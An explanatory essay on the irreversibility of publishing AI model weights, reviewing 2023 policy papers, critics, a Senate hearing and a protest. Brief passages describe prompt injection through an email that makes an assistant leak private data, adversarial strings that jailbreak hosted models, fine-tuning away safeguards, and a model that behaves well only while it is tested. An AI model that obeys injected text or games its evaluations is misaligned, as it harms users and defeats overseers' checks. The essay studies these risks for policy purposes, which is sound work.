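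Their case holds however that dispute is resolved, because people also find new abilities in finished models. Users discovered that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. Fine-tuning a model or connecting it to a search engine can also extend its abilities. Tests at launch cannot cover techniques that people invent later.

The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers cannot reliably keep a model from causing harm once people are using it. Some users find prompts that get around its refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant processing it to send the attacker its owner's private data. The same output is often harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and the developer cannot know the setting in advance.

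The Proliferation Problem starts from cost. The most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A model or its abilities can spread through weight release, theft or replication, and Anderljung and colleagues give five examples:

| Original | What followed | Time | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
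| StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of realistic faces | Fake social media accounts used its pictures | Immediate | Weight release |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures | OpenFold, a public model of similar ability | About 2 years | Replication |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher | About 7 months | Replication |
| LLaMA | Copies on several websites | About 1 week | Leak |
| ChatGPT | Stanford's Alpaca | About 3 months | Fine-tuning LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers |

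These events differ widely. DeepMind didn't release Gopher, so it gave the public no access to a GPT-3-class model. Alpaca fell short of the model it imitated. The authors caution that the examples may not be typical and that some may be harmless. The list is good evidence that one developer is seldom the only one with an ability for long, but it doesn't show how soon criminals get hold of it.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss open-sourcing under the Proliferation Problem. They say it can be "an important public good" because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. For frontier models, however, they suggest waiting "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". They compare this to security researchers keeping quiet about a flaw until the affected company has a patch. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it held back GPT-2, and neither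 comparison makes clear what would end the wait.

The concern in this part of the paper is who gets the model, because regulators can supervise a few companies but not criminals or hostile governments. Theft and replication raise the same concern, so the Proliferation Problem is broader than the developer's inability to take back a release.

### How the problems combine

Anderljung and colleagues make the point about undoing a release in a footnote on unexpected capabilities. They observe that people may learn how important it was to contain a model only "after it has already been open-sourced, reproduced, or stolen".

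Each of the problems would be easier to manage without the others. If tests before launch found every dangerous ability, developers could publish only harmless models, and it would hardly matter that they could not recall them. If safeguards withstood every attack, a dangerous ability would do little damage even after the weights were published. If the weights never left the developer's servers, the developer could deal with unexpected dangers as it found them. But a developer that publishes a frontier model may later discover a danger it had missed, and by then people can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

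A release being final matters more when the tests are less reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten dangerous models come up for approval and the tests catch nine. If the tenth model's developer hosts it and notices the danger after three months, the public is exposed for three months. If the weights are public, the exposure might last three years, until defences improve or people stop using the model, so publication adds 33 months. It would add nothing if the tests caught all ten models, and 33 months for each of the five missed models if they caught only five.

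### Responding after launch

Anderljung and colleagues propose four safety standards. Developers should assess a model's risks before launch, partly by testing for dangerous abilities, and let outside experts examine it. They should match the form of deployment to the risk, and they should keep monitoring the model and respond to what they learn. For matching deployment to risk, the paper contains a sketch with four levels. It does not discuss open release at each level, so the last column here is an inference:

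| Result of the risk assessment | Proposed treatment | What follows for public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk very unlikely, even if people later enhance the model | No extra restrictions | The developer can release them |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limits on giving weights to high-risk parties, and close monitoring for perhaps 12 months | Release has to wait |
| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | Identity checks, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some applications | Release would defeat the restrictions |
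| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | No deployment, protection against theft, possibly deletion | No release |

The 12-month wait keeps open the choice of whether to release the weights, but a year of hosted use without clear evidence of severe risk would be only modest reassurance about releasing them.

Under the monitoring standard, developers should regularly repeat a brief risk assessment, perhaps every three months, and collect reports of incidents. If the risk turns out to be higher than they thought, they should tighten the restrictions and be able to withdraw the model at short notice. Anderljung and colleagues use the irreversibility argument most directly when they write that one way to keep that ability is "by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe".

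A footnote adds that changing the terms of access may "only be possible if the model has not yet proliferated", and calls this ability "one key reason" for staged release and structured access. It was a key reason in Shevlane's case for structured access, but not in OpenAI's case for the staged release of GPT-2. By 2023, a group that included Brundage was treating it as a standard justification for staged release.

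A developer that publishes a model's weights can still meet part of the monitoring standard. It can keep testing the model and collecting incident reports, but it cannot restrict or withdraw the model in response to the findings.

### Tests before launch and corrections after it

In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues described in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* how developers should test for such dangers. Seven of the 21 authors also contributed to the paper on frontier regulation. The tests concerned harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One set would establish what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or manipulating people, and another whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, the group advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to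 cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own.

A few such tests already existed. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had checked whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. But Shevlane and colleagues did not expect tests to catch everything. Testers cannot foresee every route to harm, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much step-by-step prompting improved it. A model might also become more dangerous when people combine it with tools that do not yet exist.

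For these reasons, Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to keep reviewing a model after launch and be ready to "adjust or terminate" its deployment at any time. They used "deployment" to mean building the model into a product or offering it through an API, and did not discuss publishing weights. They therefore assumed that developers would have control they would lose by publishing the weights. They recommended fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, but warned that the data and methods used for this could help attackers if they spread.

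In *Deployment corrections* (2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Ee and Williams considered what a developer can do when testing fails to catch a problem. They listed five kinds of correction that a developer can make after launch: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, prohibiting certain applications, and shutting the model down. The milder options matter because a company that can only choose between shutdown and doing nothing may do nothing for too long.

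At the start of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues warn that these corrections are "largely unenforceable" for models with public weights, such as BLOOM and Llama 2. They treat control over access as a prerequisite for everything else they propose. They advise developers to keep that control and look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, and they ask policymakers to explore whether they could require it for high-risk models.

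One of the paper's invented scenarios extends the problem to other companies. Someone leaks the weights of a capable model, and users use it to devise attacks on a stronger model that another company hosts. The stronger model starts giving out dangerous information, including a way to make rabies airborne. The host has to shut down its own model because nobody can recall the leaked one. It then uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences.

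O'Brien and colleagues see limits to what hosting can solve. If a user has already circulated the design of a pathogen, closing the account will not stop it from spreading. Companies may also hesitate to withdraw a model that their customers depend on. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to rely on them.

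For models with public weights, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the owners of cloud data centres could help to identify a customer running a harmful model on a large scale and cut off the customer's computing power.

### From standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to bring together AI developers, academics, safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives to write detailed versions of the paper's safety standards. Developers would have to register and report on their frontier models, and the law would protect whistleblowers, so that regulators knew what companies were building. Enforcement could begin with voluntary certification, though the authors doubted this would be enough. A supervisory authority could fine companies that broke the rules, or governments could require a licence.

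A licence to deploy a frontier model would work much like approval for a new drug. The authors also considered licences for development, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its launch, and a deployment licence would then come too late. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and that requiring it for the AI systems of 2023 could be excessive.

Anderljung and colleagues did not propose a ban on open release. Their most specific suggestion about it is in an appendix on how to define frontier AI in law. One option was to cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more in computing. But a developer could stay just under the limit and publish the weights, and someone else could then train the model past it. To address this, they suggested minimal requirements for publishing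 models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount. They did not specify the requirements. At the same price per operation, a model trained with a hundredth of that amount would cost about $1 million, so the rule could affect many developers far from the frontier.

### Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, who had been undecided about GPT-2 in 2019, firmly opposed the proposals. His reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), appeared the same month. It began as a critical review. Anderljung and his co-author Jade Leung had agreed to the review and gave Howard drafts to work from. Yonadav Shavit, another co-author, helped him strengthen his criticism of their paper.

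Howard agreed that weights are easy to copy, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if AI became extremely powerful, people who lacked access would steal the weights, bribe someone to get them or train their own models. He thought hundreds of companies could afford the roughly $100 million that GPT-4 may have cost, and that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model. Large companies, governments and thieves would then have the most powerful AI, while everyone else would have only a restricted service.

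Howard disputed the premise that withholding weights keeps a model away from dangerous people. He went further and wrote that only global surveillance of computers and the bombing of data centres could achieve the kind of safety the paper described. His objection is serious for any rule that needs perfect containment, but a rule can be useful even if some people get around it. Withholding GPT-2's weights did not stop two students from copying the model, but it delayed access for people who could not have copied it themselves.

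Howard also rejected the premise that governments need to regulate model development. He argued that a model is a mathematical function and harms nobody until someone uses it, so he preferred to regulate risky applications, hold people liable for misuse, and protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected rules for particular sectors to help, but not to restrain criminals and hostile states, which are harder to regulate than a hospital or a bank. They also welcomed direct protections, such as having DNA synthesis companies check orders for dangerous sequences. Howard's alternatives therefore complement their plan well, but liability does little to deter someone the police cannot find.

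He argued that the proposed standards were incompatible with open-source frontier models. Anyone could fine-tune an open model, so even an exact copy of an approved commercial model could not offer the same guarantees. This is slightly too strong, since the authors would allow the release of a model that is very unlikely to pose severe risks even after enhancement. But showing that a model meets this condition would have taken better tests than existed in 2023, so he was right in practice about models near the frontier.

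Howard then used the irreversibility argument against regulation. He warned that the effects of such laws "may turn out to be impossible to undo", because the laws would give a few companies the power to protect their position, and he urged society to "preserve optionality". Governments can reverse some AI policies quickly, as the US executive order of October 2023 lasted less than 15 months. But that order did not create the licensed monopolies he feared, so it does not show whether those could be undone. Anderljung and colleagues shared some of this concern. They had warned that premature rules could become hard to change, but still concluded that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action.

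Howard's main complaint was that the paper had ignored the imbalance of power between people with a full model and people with only a restricted service. In fact, the paper had listed the centralisation of power among the possible harms of licensing, along with abuse by governments and undue influence by industry. As remedies, it suggested wide access to AI systems judged to be low-risk and action against companies that abuse their market dominance. These remedies only partly answer Howard, because access to low-risk systems does not narrow the gap for the most powerful systems, which were the ones that worried him.

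### Could licensing work?

Critics had begun arguing against licensing before the paper appeared. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling for a new agency to license the most capable AI. On 10 June 2023, a month before Howard's reply, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*.

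Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the premise that a government can keep the number of capable developers small. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the licensing rules, so the government would have to monitor data centres, which would become harder as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best public language models of the time, could be trained for less than $1 million, and concluded that licensing would at most "buy a few years of time".

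If the cost of training language models fell at the rate measured for image classifiers, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about eight and a half years. Costs may well fall faster for language models, but even a delay of a few years could be valuable if governments used it to strengthen defences. Publishing the weights of such a model would end the delay at once, however much the model cost to train.

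Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan partly depends on training remaining expensive. They wrote that if millions of people could build a frontier model, it might be better to regulate how people use such models and to protect society against dangerous uses. They and their critics thus agreed that restrictions on development might stop working, and differed mainly on whether the time gained would justify the restrictions.

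Narayanan and Kapoor thought the harms of licensing included reliance on a few companies. A flaw in one widely used model could expose thousands of apps, and a job applicant could receive the same automated rejection from every employer. A few developers would also decide what counts as acceptable speech. Licensing can be both unenforceable and a threat to competition if honest companies obey the rules and criminals don't. Narayanan and Kapoor also granted that open-source AI has risks and needs "guardrails", which they promised to discuss later.

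Other critics doubted that regulators could define what they were licensing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that terms such as "dangerous capabilities" are hard to turn into workable rules. Carpenter (2024) raised a similar problem with copying US drug approval, where the regulator at least knows what the product is. Anderljung and colleagues had admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law.

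The Stanford brief favours independent audits and the reporting of harmful incidents, which would let a government learn about AI without first deciding which models are dangerous. Both could also cover models with public weights.

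## How did the 2023 paper on open-sourcing make weight release a separate decision?

Anderljung and colleagues mentioned irreversibility mostly in footnotes, because they were writing about the regulation of frontier AI as a whole. Two months later, in September 2023, Seger and colleagues published a paper about one decision within that subject, whether a developer should make a model's weights public. They concluded that a developer planning to release weights should assess the risks more thoroughly than it otherwise would.

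Elizabeth Seger, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, led a group of 22 authors, including Anderljung, from think tanks, universities and research institutes. None of them listed an AI company as an employer, unlike some of the group behind the paper on frontier regulation. They noted that being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

### Which models the paper covers

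Seger and colleagues call a model open-source if at least its architecture and trained weights are public. They use "highly capable" for models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They avoid the word "frontier" because the frontier moves and a model that has fallen behind it can still be dangerous. They worry about extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. For example, a model might help a non-expert obtain a biological weapon or help a criminal attack an electricity grid.

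Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 arguably fell short of this threshold. They judged this using Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released that month, which sorts models into safety levels. Anthropic placed the models of the time at level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but adds little to what a search engine provides. Seger and colleagues mainly had in mind models at level 3, where access to the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

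"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" is less clear about how soon models too risky to release might arrive. Its abstract refers to models "likely to be developed in the near future", and the paper advises developers and governments to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose that risk. But in a footnote to its first recommendation, the paper declines to predict how risky the next generation will be and does not claim that any existing model is too risky to release. These statements are compatible, since people can prepare for a danger without forecasting it, but the abstract alone suggests a firmer forecast than the footnote supports.

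### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument is this:

1. Some models that developers may soon build could help people cause extreme harm.
2. Once the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and strengthen dangerous abilities, so tests of the restricted model do not show what the published one can do.
3. Publishing such a model would probably help attackers more than defenders.
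4. Nobody can withdraw a published model or make its users install a fix.
5. Other arrangements can provide much of the good that openness does, at less risk.
6. Developers should therefore keep the weights of some highly capable models private, at least initially.

Removing a filter takes almost no skill, while strengthening a dangerous ability takes suitable data, computing power and roughly the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course. Seger and colleagues were still concerned, because the number of people with such skills was growing and an attacker might need only a few outputs from the model. For example, finding a single serious flaw in a power grid's software could be enough.

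Published weights can also help people attack models that stay on a company's servers. In July 2023, researchers used the weights of two public models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked against GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. This was a small real-world precedent for O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenario, in which people use a leaked model to attack a hosted one.

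To judge whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, Seger and colleagues borrowed the questions that Shevlane and Dafoe had asked about scientific research. They compared ordinary software with highly capable models:

| Question | A flaw in ordinary software | A flaw in a highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it without publication? | Probably, since such flaws are easy to find | Less likely, since publication tells attackers much more |
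| How hard is it to develop a fix? | Usually easy | Often slow and expensive, partly because nobody fully understands how the models work |
| Does the fix solve the problem? | Usually completely | Often only in part |
| Does the fix reach users? | Easily, through automatic updates | Nobody can ensure that it does |

The 2023 paper called its conclusion tentative, because the balance of risks and benefits depends on the model, its uses and which components the developer releases. It also pointed out that remedying misuse may require changes to society, which take much longer than a software patch.

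### What irreversibility adds

In their summary, Seger and colleagues give three reasons for their concern: the potential for extreme risks, the way openness shifts the balance towards attackers, and the existence of less risky alternatives. They do not list irreversibility there, but they raise it in the introduction, where they write that "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize", and later say that it intensifies the harms of release.

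Some of those harms come from unintended flaws. When people give a published model new tasks, fine-tune it or connect it to other software, its flaws remain. If the developer publishes a fix, many users never hear of it, or they find that the new version does not work with the rest of their system. Seger and colleagues report that even people who build on ordinary open-source software fail to install patches more often than not.

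Other users refuse a safety fix because it would remove an ability they want. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator may prefer an old version that still allows it, and may keep quiet about a flaw so that nobody fixes it. Attackers have the strongest reason to refuse a fix. Most people who refuse one to keep an ability probably mean no harm, but they help keep the flawed version in circulation.

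If irreversibility intensifies harm, a developer needs better evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, though irreversibility doesn't show that a particular model is dangerous and makes no difference to a harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring 10 units more benefit than hosting it, and that a hidden danger, if there is one, would cause 10 units of harm a month. A developer hosting the model would end the harm after three months, while public copies would cause it for three years, 33 months longer. Publishing is the better choice only if the chance of a hidden danger is below about 3%. If the developer could recall the copies after six months, it could accept a chance of up to about 33%.

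In their recommendations, Seger and colleagues give irreversibility as a reason for more thorough risk assessment. They also use it to argue for government intervention, alongside the worry that release could spread the ability to do great harm. Courts could encourage care by holding developers liable for harm they should have foreseen, but only regulation can enforce precautions before the weights are public. The timing matters more for weights than for a hosted model, which a company can still withdraw after a court or regulator steps in.

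### Why software is an imperfect guide

Supporters of release often pointed to the success of open-source software such as Linux, which volunteers helped to build and whose core now underpins several competitors to Windows and macOS. Openness lets outsiders find bugs, adapt programs to their own needs and limit the power of large companies. Seger and colleagues agreed that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits for most software, and for most AI up to that point. They doubted that this would continue for highly capable models, partly because of difficulty with patching.

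An AI model also consists of separate components, so it has no single "source" to open. In an appendix, Seger and colleagues list more than 20 components and explain what each one lets people do. Anyone with the trained weights and the architecture can run or fine-tune the finished model cheaply. The loss function, a formula that measures the model's performance during training, mainly helps people understand how to train similar models. These differences are the paper's most concrete reason for making weight release a separate decision.

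Cost also sets AI apart from software like Linux. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of a new foundation model at $10 million to $100 million and cited a projection that it would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. Outsiders can adapt a published model but can rarely afford to build its successor, so openness spreads power less widely than it did with Linux.

Their figures also show that withholding weights has limits, because the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. They estimated that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, whereas a model of similar quality would have cost about $450,000 by September 2022. Keeping weights private therefore protects against less wealthy groups only for a while, as with GPT-2.

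The contrast with software is somewhat overstated. When Seger and colleagues compare attackers with defenders, they assume that automatic updates spread software patches easily, but they later report that people who build on open-source software often fail to install them. Both can be true, since a phone may update itself while a company's server does not. The clearer difference is that some users have a reason to refuse a safety fix for an AI model.

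Seger and colleagues also argued that openness helps more with complex safety problems than with simple bugs, a difference that the comparison with software might hide. A developer can easily fix a simple bug, such as a glitch in an interface, without outside help. But many people experimenting with a model will find problems that its developer missed, such as an ability that appears only when someone prompts or fine-tunes the model in a new way. Some of these people may be looking for ways to misuse it.

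The claim that AI differs from software is not by itself an argument for secrecy. Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, likewise finds that the practices and benefits of open-source software "are not fully transferable to AI", and proposes using ideas from other disciplines to work out what openness in AI should mean.

### Substitutes for openness

If only release could provide the benefits of openness, withholding a model would mean giving them all up. Seger and colleagues therefore looked for other ways to provide each of three benefits:

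| Benefit | Where release helps most | Substitutes | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check the model | Complex safety problems | Independent audits, tests by people who try to make the model misbehave, rewards for reporting safety failures | Developers may choose friendly auditors or give them too little access |
| AI improves faster | New applications of existing models | Plugins that someone reviews before publication, special APIs for researchers, downloads for vetted partners | Developers may favour research that serves their interests |
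| More people share control of AI | Taking part in development | Citizens' assemblies, company boards with public representatives, regulation | Industry may gain too much influence over regulators |

Some of these substitutes already existed in 2023. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4, although auditors had no common standards. OpenAI had held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT, offering $20,000 in API credits as prizes, and received more than 1,500 submissions. The company learned which attacks were most common, but the contestants found few problems that its own testers had missed. APIs that would let researchers examine a model more deeply were still mostly proposals.

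Research into models' inner workings is the hardest case because it requires full or nearly full access. Seger and colleagues argued that existing techniques did not work on the largest models, so publishing their weights would not help this research much yet. This argument was reasonable in 2023, but it weakens as the techniques improve.

Downloads for vetted partners fit poorly with the rest of the argument. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent, because a set of weights usually takes up less than 256 gigabytes and people can share it without leaving a trace. LLaMA had leaked from a download arrangement of this kind. Seger and colleagues recommended background checks and a unique fingerprint in each copy. A fingerprint might reveal whose copy leaked, but it would not help the developer get the weights back.

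Seger and colleagues treated control over AI as four separate matters, namely who develops it, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. Publishing weights lets many more people help develop AI. But it can also strengthen the company that publishes them, because the company can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Publishing weights does least to give the general public a say in how society governs AI. To give the public more say, they suggested measures such as a "golden share", which can outvote all of a company's other shares. A trust would hold the share, and a committee of randomly selected citizens could run the trust.

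Most of these substitutes still require someone's permission to use the model. Seger and colleagues recognised the danger that researchers might work independently but only on questions for which the developer granted access. They proposed that an outside body, perhaps the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, decide who gets access. This would make the decisions fairer, but a researcher could still be refused, which cannot happen to someone who already has the weights.

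### Five recommendations

Seger and colleagues ended with five recommendations. Developers and governments should accept that publishing certain highly capable models would be too dangerous, "at least initially". Rigorous risk assessments should inform each release decision. Developers should consider alternatives to open-sourcing that provide some of the same benefits. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on detailed standards for releasing each component of a model. Governments should supervise open-source models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

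The paper makes weight release a separate decision mainly through its recommendation on risk assessment. Before publishing the weights, a developer has to find out how easily people could remove the safeguards and what abilities they could add by fine-tuning, so testers need to fine-tune the model themselves. If the safeguards are easy to remove, Seger and colleagues think it is often better for the model not to have the dangerous ability. They note that Stability AI removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion because users could easily disable the first version's filter.

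The first recommendation applies "at least initially" rather than permanently, since safety methods and society's defences may improve. But Seger and colleagues did not say how to measure such progress or how long a developer should wait. OpenAI had left the same questions unanswered for GPT-2, as had Anderljung and colleagues for frontier models.

One practical answer is to release a model once stronger ones exist. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the release of its gpt-oss models partly because they were behind frontier models, including its own GPT-5, which it released two days later. But being behind the frontier is not enough for Seger and colleagues, who chose the term "highly capable" because older models can remain dangerous.

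### Staged release with an API

Seger and colleagues also revived staged release, citing the 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues and Shevlane's thesis. OpenAI had published the weights of a larger version of GPT-2 at each stage, so it could not undo any of them. In the procedure that Seger and colleagues describe, the developer instead offers successively larger versions through an API, studies how people use them and improves the safeguards before moving on. It can reverse any of these steps, and it sees the results before it decides whether to take the irreversible step of publishing the weights.

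Staged release also partially tests whether a model is fit for release. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, people will probably misuse the published model, because they can remove those safeguards. A trial without problems would be weaker evidence of safety, since API users cannot modify the model freely. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that staged release delays a model's benefits and may let less careful competitors win customers, unless regulation requires staged release across the industry.

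### People and ideas from 2019

Aviv Ovadya, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had introduced the term "access ratchet" with Jess Whittlestone in 2019. At the time, they did not argue for any particular approach to publication. They grouped models with code, training data and nuclear blueprints as "data hazards", which mainly help people who have some technical ability but no access to excellent researchers. The 2023 paper treated public weights as the dividing line and recommended that developers sometimes not make weights public.

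A second paper by Whittlestone and Ovadya, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), helps explain the change. It traced much of the disagreement over publication to different beliefs about the risks, whether restrictions work, and how soon much more powerful systems would arrive. Seger and colleagues thought that the risks could become extreme, that restrictions could reduce them, and that developers should prepare immediately for more capable models. Someone who rejects any of these beliefs has much less reason to accept their conclusion, even though nobody disputes that release is irreversible.

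Whittlestone and Ovadya had also warned that labs might use the danger of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves, and they wanted outside institutions to make such decisions more legitimate. Seger and colleagues repeated the warning and proposed similar outside oversight.

Seger and colleagues thank Irene Solaiman and Toby Shevlane for comments. They reproduce Solaiman's gradient of access and rely on Shevlane's work on structured access. They also thank Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that had argued for publishing weights. The acknowledgements show that Seger and colleagues consulted people with different views on release, though not that those people agreed with the paper.

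### How readers responded

The most detailed criticism came in *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023), in which a pseudonymous blogger checked the sources that Seger and colleagues had cited on biological weapons. The blogger asked whether each source showed that a language model provides information people could not easily find elsewhere, and whether it showed that lack of information is what stops people from making such weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is probably getting refined uranium, not learning how a bomb works.

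1a3orn concluded that none of the sources provided good evidence on these points. In one experiment, students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and gave advice on obtaining them, but the researchers had no comparison group using only a search engine, so they could not measure what the chatbots added. Anthropic had reported that language models without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, but it had not published its data. Another source, which Seger and colleagues cited for the danger of language models, described the risks as "still largely speculative".

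1a3orn also objected that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had supported several of the groups that produced this research, as well as the Centre for the Governance of AI. This is a reason to check the work carefully, but it does not show that the findings are wrong. The missing comparison group is a stronger objection, because it would be a defect no matter who funded the study.

A commenter on 1a3orn's post pointed out that Seger and colleagues had not called for a ban on existing models, and quoted the footnote saying so. 1a3orn accepted that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between present and future models, but replied that the paper made claims about the distant future while recommending action soon. A co-author of the paper wrote that the post made valid criticisms of the biological research the paper cited and of how strongly it presented the case.

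Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several AI researchers shared the post. It also quotes Divyansh Kaushik, a security expert, who thought a model fine-tuned for biology could be riskier than a general chatbot, but that the physical work of making a weapon would remain very difficult.

This criticism weakens the case for the first premise, that models may soon help people cause extreme harm. It doesn't challenge the claim that releasing weights is irreversible, but it makes that claim less important, since there may be less harm that can't be undone. Kapoor and colleagues also found the evidence on marginal risk insufficient. They argued in 2024 that studies of misuse often disagreed because they examined different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

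Other researchers continued the work on detailed release categories that Seger and colleagues had called for. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes a policy brief that splits Solaiman's "downloadable" and "API" levels into finer ones. Its writers recommended comparing an open model's risk with the risk of closed models or older technology.

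Open-source advocates also doubted that restrictions meant to apply only "initially" would ever be lifted. One commenter on 1a3orn's post would have worried much less about temporary rules but expected regulators to tighten limits over time rather than relax them. In 2025, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers warned that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could lead to "digital feudalism". The objection has some merit, because Seger and colleagues' proposal had no mechanism to force a developer or government to reconsider withholding a model.

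Evidence about 2023 models is a poor guide to later ones. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Seger and colleagues could have accepted that wording, but they would also have asked what the model could do once people fine-tuned it.

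## How did governments and campaigners take up the argument?

While researchers refined the case for caution about releasing weights, the claim that nobody can take back a release spread to a Senate hearing, a street protest and government papers. The claim changed little, but the people who repeated it made very different demands.

### Three witnesses in the Senate

On 25 July 2023, seven weeks after their letter to Meta about LLaMA, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley questioned three witnesses about regulating AI. The witnesses were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had helped invent deep learning, the method behind modern AI; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic. All three worried about open release, but in the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), only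 Amodei argues directly that release ends the developer's control.

Amodei explained that a company hosting a model can monitor its use, alter the model and revoke a user's access. After an uncontrolled release, the company can do none of this: "It's entirely out of your hands." But he said that small and medium-sized open models had benefits that might outweigh their risks, and that the risks of the models released so far were "relatively limited". He worried that models two or three years away might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open release to develop safeguards that are hard to remove.

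Anthropic sold access to hosted models, so it stood to gain from limits on free competitors. But Amodei's description of what a host can do is easy to check, and his concession about existing models weakened the case for immediate limits. The press release *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, quotes the remark about losing control but omits the list of controls that came before it.

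Elsewhere in the hearing, Amodei predicted that testers would at least once approve a model that turned out to be unsafe, so he wanted a way to recall or modify models after launch. He did not mention open release at that point, but Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that month that such corrections depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

Bengio came closest to asking for a halt. When Blumenthal asked for remedies for election disinformation, he answered that one immediate fix was "to avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models", because a malicious person could take a published model and cheaply fine-tune it, for example to behave like an internet troll. He thought government could act effectively because very few companies could train such models. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) proposed allowing only licensed people and organisations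 to have trained models above some level of ability. To avoid concentrating power, a substantial share of the licence holders would have a duty to spread the benefits. In both places he argued from who would get the model and how little skill they would need, not from the claim that a release cannot be undone.

Russell wanted regulators to remove AI systems from the market if they broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, replied that many consumers had ignored product recalls he had handled. Public weights make this problem worse, for the same reasons that some users refuse safety patches.

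In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) also proposed that providers must be able to shut down a system and any copies it makes of itself. A developer that had published its weights could not meet this requirement for copies on other people's machines. Russell did not say this explicitly, but he warned that open-source models would make enforcement increasingly difficult and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible".

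Russell proposed changing the hardware. Only a few manufacturers can make advanced chips, so governments might require chips that run a program only with proof that it is safe. If this worked, a published model still could not be recalled, but people might be unable to run it on new machines. Russell admitted that the change would be a huge undertaking, and older computers would presumably still run whatever their owners chose.

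### "Irreversible proliferation"

Two months later, campaigners used the claim as a slogan. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) announced a demonstration outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September, organised by Holly Elmore. The protesters demanded that Meta stop publishing its model weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation".

*Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, a call to join the protesters, describes Meta's frontier models as "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone with the weights can remove the safety measures. The word "irreversible" in the title adds the claim that Meta cannot correct this problem after releasing the weights.

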